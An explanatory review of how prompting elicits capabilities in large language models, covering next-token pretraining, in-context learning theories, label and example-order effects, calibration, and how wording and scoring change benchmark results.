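# Prompting large language models: what it elicits, how it changes measured capability, and which limits of pretraining remain

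## Prompting, pretraining and the limits named in 2020

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompting means changing the text without changing the weights. A user may reword a question, add worked examples, paste in a document, ask for reasoning before the answer, or generate several answers and keep one. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output, and catalogues 58 text-only prompting techniques.

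The choice of prompt can determine whether a model passes a test, so it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model can do. It also bears on a dispute that OpenAI helped start in 2020 with its model GPT-3, about whether a model that learned by predicting text has weaknesses that no prompt can fix.

### Training on the next token

In pretraining, a program first splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model takes a stretch of text as input and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already in it.

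The GPT-2 paper, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, treats the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens as a product of such predictions:

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Each factor is one guess, which the model makes using only the tokens to the left. Training minimises the average of −log *p* over all the guesses. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one it gave 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or whether the token mattered.

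Pretraining produces a base model, which has had no further training to follow instructions or to reason. The model generates text by sampling a token from the probabilities it predicts, adding the token to the end of the text, and running again.

Radford and colleagues argued that a model can learn useful tasks by predicting ordinary web text, because the text contains many examples of people doing them. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million documents, gathered from links that Reddit users had approved of. Some of these documents gave a phrase in French, then the words "translated to English", then the English. To predict the English well, a model has to translate the French. A translation program estimates *p*(output | input), whereas a general model estimates *p*(output | input, task). On this view, the task can be stated in plain words as part of the text.

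An experiment on summarization with GPT-2 shows the effect of prompting, and how weak it was at first. The experiment added "TL;DR:" (web shorthand for a summary) to news articles and let GPT-2 continue. The first three sentences it wrote scored 21.4 on an average of ROUGE measures, which count the overlap with a reference summary. Without the cue, the same weights scored 15.0. The cue clearly changed what the model did but did not make it good at summarizing, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

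### Context and post-training

A model's context is all the text it can use when it produces a token. GPT-2's context could hold 1,024 tokens and GPT-3's could hold 2,048. The weights define a fixed function from contexts to probabilities, so a new context changes the model's behaviour even though the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adopted the style and subject of the preceding text.

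This makes a base model awkward to use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) pointed out that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which differs from doing what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. GPT-3 responds with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a page that opens with such a line may well be a list of exercises. The response doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing.

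OpenAI's remedy was post-training, which is any training after pretraining that changes the model's weights, or parameters. People wrote good answers to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce outputs that this model would rank highly. The human rankers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They still preferred InstructGPT models when GPT-3's prompt included a prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode".

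OpenAI suggested that one way to think about this tuning is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach the model much. This evidence is indirect, because a small amount of training could still teach something new, and whether reinforcement learning does so is still debated.

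### From a model for each task to a prompt for each task

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google established this approach in *BERT*. Their model learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. For each task, they then added a small output layer and continued training all the weights, using between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples for the tasks in the GLUE language benchmark. The method set records on eleven tasks and the extra training took little compute, but each task needed its own copy of the model.

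Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, had three objections to this arrangement. Each new task needs a fresh set of labelled examples, often thousands of them. A large model that trains on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score flatters its real ability. And people manage without, since a short instruction or a couple of examples is usually enough for them. The paper's alternative was to train one model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and then leave its weights alone. Whatever was specific to a task went into the context. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, in which a "shot" is a worked example:

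- zero-shot: an instruction in ordinary language and no examples;
- one-shot: an instruction and one example;
- few-shot: as many examples as the context holds, typically 10 to 100, with or without an instruction.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) used the term "in-context learning" to mean doing a task better because of examples or information in the context, with no change to the model's weights. It used "prompt" more narrowly than people do today. In a request to translate "llama" into French, it counted only "llama" as the prompt and the rest as a task description. Schulhoff and colleagues note that later papers call the entire string the prompt.

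On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% with 64 examples, with no documents to consult. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, reached 50.1% after fine-tuning on such questions, and 60.5% in a version with extra pretraining aimed at question answering. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 was some sixteen times larger. A 13-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series scored 57.5% with 64 examples, between the two T5 results. Prompting had become a serious rival to fine-tuning, but it did not always score higher. On Natural Questions, another question set, the full GPT-3 scored 29.9% few-shot, against 36.6% for the better of the fine-tuned T5 models.

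Fine-tuning also makes a lasting change to the model's weights, whereas a prompt works only while it is in the context, and the model has to process it again each time. But prompting lets one set of weights serve any number of tasks, and switching between them only requires changing the prompt.

### Lacking a capability and not showing it

The 64 TriviaQA examples are different questions from the test question and, except by chance, do not contain its answer. Including them still raised the score by seven points. At least some of the facts behind the additional correct answers must therefore have been in the weights already, but the zero-shot prompt did not elicit them.

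Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. Results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, illustrate this. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were valid continuations of the sentence but did not end it. The model had no indication that its answer had to be the final word. A filter that blocked common continuation words raised accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2% without changing the weights. Brown and colleagues addressed the same problem through the prompt. They recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones first, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With only one solved exercise, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than the zero-shot score.

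A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that has the capability may still fail under most prompts. Success is better evidence, but the prompt may have supplied what the model lacked. For example, a model that answers from a document in its context has shown that it can read the document, but not that it already knew the answer.

Newer models show the same split. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined three models that did not offer "non-causal" solutions unprompted in stories and problem-solving tasks. When asked directly for such content, they produced it in 80–87% of trials. The researchers ran only 90 of these trials, which they added after the main study and did not preregister. The results are enough to show that the models could produce the content, but not how common such hidden abilities are.

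The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the best score it could reach with better elicitation. Testers can't observe that best score directly, and their best result so far is only a lower bound on it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes this geometrically, with tests revealing an inner region of behaviour, better elicitation enlarging that region, and an outer bound that has to come from another source. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the result.

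### What the GPT-3 paper conceded

Brown and colleagues acknowledged faults in their method, some of them specific to GPT-3. The model's longer texts lost coherence, it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and it did little better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences, even when given examples. They suspected that it did poorly on these comparison tasks partly because it processed text only from left to right.

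"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes the pretraining objective as a "more fundamental limitation" that would affect any attempt to scale up models of this kind. The objective weights every token equally, regardless of which predictions matter more. It also requires every task to be framed as a prediction, although a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal. In addition, a model trained only on text has no experience of video or the physical world, so it lacks a great deal of context. For these reasons, the paper says that pure prediction is likely to hit limits, and it proposes adding objectives learned from people, reinforcement learning and images. This was a forecast, and none of the paper's experiments isolated the objective as the cause of a particular failure.

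"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists two further problems. GPT-3 saw far more text in pretraining than a person sees in a lifetime. It was also unclear whether few-shot prompting teaches a model anything or merely helps it recognise a task from training, which the paper calls "a limitation, or at least uncertainty". The paper describes a spectrum, from prompt examples that closely match something in the training data to the model learning a skill from scratch. According to the paper, translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using an invented word seem more like new learning. Schulhoff and colleagues still warn that the "learning" in in-context learning can mislead, because the model may already have had the skill.

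Later debate added limits to the list. The six below are the ones that changes to a prompt, or to the software that supplies it, might plausibly affect, and each is a hypothesis to test. The list below leaves out the lack of experience beyond text because that has more to do with the training data.

1. The model may only recognise tasks it met in training. This comes from the GPT-3 paper, as an open question. The test is whether examples in a prompt can teach a task that the training text did not contain.
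2. It does a fixed amount of computation per token. This is a later addition to the list, though it follows from the design: GPT-3 sends every token through the same 96 layers, whether a comma comes next or the result of a long multiplication. Does writing out intermediate steps get round it?
3. Its training rewards likely text, not correct text. The root of this is in the 2020 complaint about the objective. The sharper version came with InstructGPT, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that larger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent and can produce untruthful answers. What needs testing is how far prompts and repeated attempts can bring the likely answer and the correct one together.
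4. Its knowledge stops at its training data. The paper's limitations section does not mention this, although the web crawl behind GPT-3 ended in 2019. The question for later evidence is how well documents in the context make up for what the weights lack.
5. It keeps nothing it learns in use. This too joined the list later, and it is the price of leaving the weights alone. It remains to test whether notes and memory outside the model amount to lasting learning.
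6. It needs far more text than a person does. Brown and colleagues said so themselves, and hoped that quick learning from a prompt was a step towards human efficiency. Whether it offsets the slow learning that comes first is again a matter for evidence.

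## Examples in the prompt: recognising a task or learning one

The solved examples that raised GPT-3's TriviaQA score may only have shown the model which of its existing skills to use. If examples in a prompt never do more than that, a model can only recognise tasks it met in training, which is the first limit on the list. Alternatively, a model may be able to learn a new task from the examples.

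### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the recognition view a mathematical form. They start from the premise that documents stay on their subject. A model predicts the later lines of a short biography better if it has inferred from the first ones that the text is a biography, in which a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. They call the hidden theme of a document its concept. For example, a prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Hardly any real document reads like this, but the lines share a concept, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

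In their formula, the prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives the weight of each concept:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(\text{concept}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{example}_i \mid \text{concept})$$

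*p*(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in the pretraining text. Each example multiplies the prior by a factor for how well the concept explains that example. A model that had learned the probabilities of its pretraining text perfectly would behave as if it did this calculation, even if it never did so explicitly, and its weights would not change.

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with labels, and only two tasks are possible. In the ordinary task a good review is labelled "positive", and in the reversed task it is labelled "negative". The ordinary task has a prior of 95% and the reversed task 5%, and each example is nine times likelier under its own task than under the other. One reversed example changes the odds for the reversed task from 5:95 to 45:95, a probability of about 32%. A second raises the odds to 405:95, or 81%, and a third to 3,645:95, or 97%.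 Even if the reversed task had a prior of one in a million, it would take only seven reversed examples to make it the likelier one. But if its prior were zero, its probability would stay at zero however many examples the prompt contained.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. This requires that the task be among the concepts of pretraining and that each example reveal more about it than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. They tested the idea on a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Transformers (the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) trained on this data did better when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. The ability to use the examples disappeared when the training data came from a single concept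 or had random transitions between tokens. It also disappeared when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the theory predicts for concepts with zero prior probability.

Models trained on the artificial data also showed some oddities of models trained on real text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, just as GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none.

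The failure on new concepts is the clearest evidence for the first limit, because the researchers knew what the training data contained. But it comes from a four-layer model trained on only five concepts. Web text contains far more, and a task that is absent from it as a whole may still consist of familiar parts, as Xie and colleagues themselves suggested. A model that had learned general operations such as copying and reordering might combine them in ways it had never seen.

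In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that when the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of them from a limited number of examples in the prompt. It does this more by identifying the task than by learning it. The proof assumes this mixture, so it doesn't show what happens with a task outside it.

### Random and reversed labels

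If examples only help a model find a familiar task, it may not matter much whether they are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. Their 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and choosing the right answer to a question. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. The researchers compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with labels drawn at random from the possible ones.

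Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples with only wrong labels often kept most of the benefit too, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification. Other changes usually hurt scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the input. Adding more examples beyond eight improved scores only slightly.

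So the examples mainly showed these models what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed. The link between a review and its label was already in the weights. This fits the Bayesian account well, but most of the tasks could have appeared in pretraining in some form. The experiment shows that a model can do without correct labels when it has already learned the task, but not what it does when the labels are the only source of information.

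In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that relied on its prior knowledge would score high, and one that followed the examples would score near zero. With 16 examples per class, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and small models generally changed their answers very little.

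Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above it at 540 billion.

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, handled "foo" and "bar" better than the base model but never fell below chance on reversed labels, whereas PaLM fell as low as 31%. Tuning seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than its ability to set them aside. Tuning does not necessarily have this effect, since text-davinci-002 had also gone through post-training.

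These results show that the labels in a prompt can matter, but they are consistent with the Bayesian account. Reversed sentiment is an unusual task with a small prior, and 32 examples are strong evidence for it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets the reversed-label results this way. The "foo" and "bar" results are slightly stronger evidence of learning, because pretraining could not have settled which word stood for a good review. The model could already tell good reviews from bad ones, but it had to learn from the prompt which word went with which.

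Other evidence fits the simple formula less well. The product over examples above treats each example alike, wherever it stands in the prompt, but Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models didn't give all the information in the context equal weight. They also found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the context, and that models can learn truly novel tasks from the context, though the models struggled to overcome preferences from pretraining completely.

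*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more technical objection. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift on average as it adds its own predictions to the data, provided the order of the data carries no information. Researchers found evidence that language models violate this property, and argued that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The Bayesian account may still be a useful approximation of how examples shift a model between familiar tasks.

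### Dozens, hundreds and thousands of examples

GPT-3's short context limited the early experiments to a few dozen examples. Longer contexts later made room for hundreds or thousands. In *Many-shot in-context learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues found that these additional examples improved results both on tasks in ordinary language and on other tasks. De Wynter notes in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) that Agarwal and colleagues' main results came from a single model.

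De Wynter's study used four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5), nine tasks and up to 100 examples, with 1.89 million test predictions per model. The tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols so that knowledge of language would help little. Among other tasks, the models had to decide whether a binary string had an even number of zeros, whether one string was another reversed, and whether a series of moves led out of a maze. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

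Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. The wording of the instructions mattered less as examples accumulated, and prompts with random words as instructions did almost as well as those with real ones. Min and colleagues had seen scores level off after about eight examples. The results probably differ because a few examples are enough to identify a familiar task such as sentiment classification, whereas the model has to infer the rule behind an arbitrary string from the examples.

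Part of the improvement came from answering in the required format more often. With two examples and no instructions, the models scored 9% on a yes-or-no question about mazes, where guessing would give about 50%. They often failed to use that format, which de Wynter counted as an error. With 100 examples, they scored 77%.

Success also varied widely between tasks that are similar in computing theory. The best prompts averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% at checking routes through a maze, although simple automata of the same class can do both. The best average was 16% at calculating a vending machine's balance, the only task that required a number as its answer, and more examples hardly helped there.

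De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. This conclusion uses an adapted version of a standard definition, "probably approximately correct" learning. Under the adapted definition, a learner has learned a task if its error is very likely to stay below a bound, even when the test items come from a different distribution than the examples. Accuracy fell as the two distributions moved further apart. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out steps before answering, although these were also the best prompts in four of the nine tasks.

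This is a demanding test, because in learning theory the test items usually come from the same distribution as the examples. The conventional methods that de Wynter ran for comparison, such as decision trees, also got worse under the shift on every task but one, so this kind of brittleness doesn't distinguish in-context learning from ordinary machine learning. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought by default. De Wynter expects these to do better but to remain inconsistent.

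### A shared boundary before and after instruction tuning

OpenAI suggested that instruction tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested a version of this claim by comparing base models given examples in the prompt with instruction-tuned models given none. They tuned 90 models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, all with at most 13 billion parameters, mainly on a mixture of 37 tasks. They compared performance on each task separately, including tasks outside the mixture.

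The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples. The scores were especially close on tasks far from the tuning data, and the tuned models solved none of these tasks that the base models could not solve with examples. Replacing informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2" hurt the performance of both kinds of model.

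Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do, and that tuning data has some further influence. They count extrapolation from the pretraining data as within those limits, so they aren't claiming that models only repeat what they have read.

The experiment supports the first half of this inference better than the second. It shows that light tuning and examples in a prompt bring out much the same abilities in these models. But this correlation could also arise because some tasks are harder for any small model. The researchers didn't examine the pretraining data, which is not public, and they acknowledge that it may have included some of the test tasks. The evidence for a link to the data comes from earlier work, such as the finding that models struggle with familiar tasks under changed assumptions, like addition in base 9. The result also doesn't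 establish where the boundary lies for much larger models, or for models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

### Rules that are new to the model

A more direct test of the first limit uses material that can't have been in the model's training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The vocabulary at least must have come from the context. The score alone doesn't show that the model learned the grammar from the book's explanations, because it could have imitated the translated sentences instead.

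*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to many fields. Specialists wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. Some invented the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others altered real facts and definitions, or used obscure and very recent documents. Each context contains everything needed for an answer, so the model doesn't have to search. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

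With it, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each of 17 criteria with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would solve only about 24% of such tasks. The models may therefore have met many of the criteria on tasks they failed.

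The errors also show that learning the new material was only part of the difficulty. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something in it, and 35% broke a formatting rule (some answers failed in more than one way). In one task, the context documented the software of a drone delivery service, and the user asked for a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a safety call that the documentation required.

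The type of rule made a large difference. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that applied legal and regulatory provisions, but most models solved less than 15% of those involving a new mathematical formalism. In the hardest of the four main categories, models had to work out the pattern from experimental data, observations or a simulated environment, and average success was about 12%. ARC-AGI-3 tests a related ability with unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to discover by playing.

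*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods for handling context better gained little over giving the model the full context. Yet it traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements. Scores were also low on *CLBench-V*, a July 2026 version of CL-bench that includes images, where the best of six models scored 0.28 overall. The CL-bench scores come from models that are now a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. Even the older scores are enough to reject the strictest form of the first limit, since the models solved hundreds of tasks using rules and facts that their weights alone did not supply.

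### Where recognition ends

Removing the context, as Dou and colleagues did, shows whether the necessary information came from the prompt, but not whether the way of using it was also new to the model. Dou and colleagues describe their tasks as combining new knowledge with reasoning abilities the model already has. For example, a model applying the law of an invented country can draw on the many judgments from real countries in its training data.

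One way to distinguish recognising a task from learning one is by the range of tasks the model could infer from the examples. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that a few pairs of English and Spanish sentences will get a model to translate, although they come nowhere near specifying how to translate, which makes this a case of recognition. The paper contrasts this with "real learning", in which the model infers a function from a continuous or combinatorial range of possibilities rather than a fixed set of skills. Fitting a straight line to some points is learning in this sense, because the method allows only straight lines, but there are infinitely many of them and the points determine which one fits. Bayes' rule describes both recognition and learning, so showing that a model behaves in a Bayesian way would not show that it only recognises tasks.

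On this definition, the remaining question about the first limit is how far the range extends beyond the training data. Researchers can study that properly only in small models whose training they control. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-2 model examples of a kind of mathematical function that was absent from its training. The model behaved as if it had picked a function from the range it had learned and adjusted it to fit the examples. When they trained a model on several kinds of function, it tended to use whichever gave the lowest error on the new task. By contrast, the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers generalised to classes of function that were absent from their pretraining.

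Research on the mechanism doesn't settle the question either. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a way a context can act on a network like a temporary change to its weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite studies for and against the related idea that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. Even if it is, the process could select a known task as well as fit a new one.

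An experiment on a large model can show that a particular word, fact or rule came from the prompt, but not that a task is new in every respect, because nobody can list all the tasks implicit in trillions of tokens of text, or all the ways of combining them. Researchers can measure how performance changes as a task becomes less familiar, and so far it has mostly fallen.

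## Instructions, wording and layout

An instruction names a task instead of demonstrating it with examples. A base model continues an instruction like any other text, as GPT-3's response to the moon-landing request showed, so the instruction works only if a good answer is a likely continuation. Early prompt writers therefore imitated documents in which the answer comes next.

Instruction tuning makes an answer the likely continuation of a request. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that widely used training datasets cover many tasks and word their requests in varied ways. A model trained on them learns to answer ordinary requests, so a user who wants a summary can ask for one. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe this kind of post-training as automating prompting strategies that already worked. They cite evidence that it made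 models less sensitive to small changes in a prompt but also less flexible.

According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models may not need carefully crafted examples, but their behaviour can still depend on phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

### The order of examples and the pull of certain labels

Reordering the examples in a prompt could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to label others as positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four examples.

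An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The 24 orders' scores on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05 with their scores on the full GPT-3. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The full GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

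Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to three biases. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its pretraining text. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The first bias also helps explain why one example can be worse than none. Accuracy on the encyclopedia task fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the label from that example.

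Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The user runs the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. If *p* is the vector of label probabilities for a real input and *p*₀ the vector for the empty one, the corrected scores are

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(Wp + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(p_0)^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

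The softmax function turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the method amounts to dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and choosing the label with the largest result. In one of the paper's prompts, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose a real review then gets 58% positive and 42% negative. Dividing gives 0.94 for positive and 1.10 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. The correction raises the threshold for a positive label from 50% to 61.8%.

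Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made it vary less between prompts. Lu and colleagues also found that it raised accuracy, but that results still varied widely with the order of the examples. As their own remedy, they had the model generate unlabelled test inputs, then chose orders that led it to use all the labels about equally often. This raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. Orders chosen using the true labels averaged 86.1%. Both remedies assume that no label should be favoured in advance, which would be wrong for a task such as detecting a rare disease.

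These biases are a clear example of the third limit, training on likely text instead of correct text. The most likely label depended partly on how common or recent a word was, and the model often had better information than its answers showed. For one prompt, just moving the threshold to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

*Order Matters* (2025) reported that it is hard to find an order of examples that works well everywhere. In logic problems, the order of the premises now matters little for some models, but the wording still matters. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises without changing the answer lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

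### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Layout can matter as much as order. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes to formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could move benchmark accuracy by tens of points (cited in Thakur, An and colleagues, *The Wording Effect*, 2026). But some of the sensitivity in such studies may come from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the permitted options, or search its reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong.

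Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the model judge's, so the instability came from crude scoring rather than from automatic scoring in general.

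Human annotators then marked a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, a model's answers under the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect. The other 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this happened for almost half. An average score can stay steady while individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out.

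Rewording the questions themselves has a larger effect. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than twenty models on several wordings of each question. In about 97% of cases, human annotators agreed with an automatic check that the meaning was unchanged. Whether a typical model succeeded depended on the wording for 55% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and for 20–24% on three tests of mathematics and tool use. The share was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, because the models mostly failed whatever the wording.

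Random variation between runs does not account for this. A smaller experiment with four models and three benchmarks sampled five answers to each of seven wordings. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

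Thakur and colleagues report even larger effects in eight open models, using an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, in the original wording. It solved only 38.2% under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. These results are extreme partly because each problem was attempted many times. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. A model guessing among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 20 tries, so success under one wording of a multiple-choice question is poor evidence of a hidden capability.

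Adding blank space to a problem made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Language models judged both the answers and whether each rewording preserved the problem. No human checked these judgments, so some answers may have been marked wrong because the rewording had changed the problem.

### Politeness, commands and expert roles

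Popular advice on prompting recommends saying "please", giving firm orders or telling the model that it is an expert. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested saying "please" and giving orders. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

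The two openings gave similar overall results. In six comparisons, the only significant difference was that "please" raised the share of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in most runs by 6.6 percentage points. The differences on individual questions could be much larger. The opening changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another. It was not possible to predict from the questions which opening would help.

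An instruction about the form of the answer had a more consistent effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions that the models got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini, but barely changed the share they got right in most runs. The instruction therefore mainly made the models' correct answers more repeatable.

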